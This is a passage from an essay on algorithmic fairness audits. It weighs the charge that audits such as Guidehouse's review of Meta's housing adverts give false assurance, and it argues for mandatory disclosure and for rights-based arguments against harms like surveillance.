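An honest audit can also mislead people about what it covers. Guidehouse confirmed that Meta had met its targets for housing adverts, and there is no reason to doubt Guidehouse's calculations. But someone who heard only that Meta had passed an independent review might conclude that its job adverts were also fair, or that more people were now seeing housing adverts. Imana and colleagues' results suggest that both conclusions would be wrong.

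However, audits have also given regulators and courts evidence that would otherwise have been hard to get. Investigations by journalists and academics preceded the American case against Meta, and the Dutch and French rulings followed Global Witness's tests. The companies had not invited these audits, and the charge of false assurance applies mainly to audits that companies pay for. Paid audits can also provide useful evidence if they contain enough detail. New York State's Comptroller reread published audits and found potential problems that the city had missed, which would have been impossible if the employers had published only that they had passed.

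The charge that audits give false assurance is therefore a good argument against certificates that report no numbers, but not against audits in general. Imana and colleagues could criticise the Meta settlement because its targets, formula and compliance reports were public. A law that requires audits should require at least as much disclosure, including the number of people in each group and a list of what the auditor did not test.

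Audits are badly suited to measuring some harms, and publishing more detail would not help with these. Birhane and colleagues mention the growing power of a few large companies and self-censorship by people who fear surveillance. A face recognition system could have equal error rates for every group and still discourage people from joining a protest. Birhane and colleagues argue that opposing such a system requires moral or rights-based arguments as well as audits.
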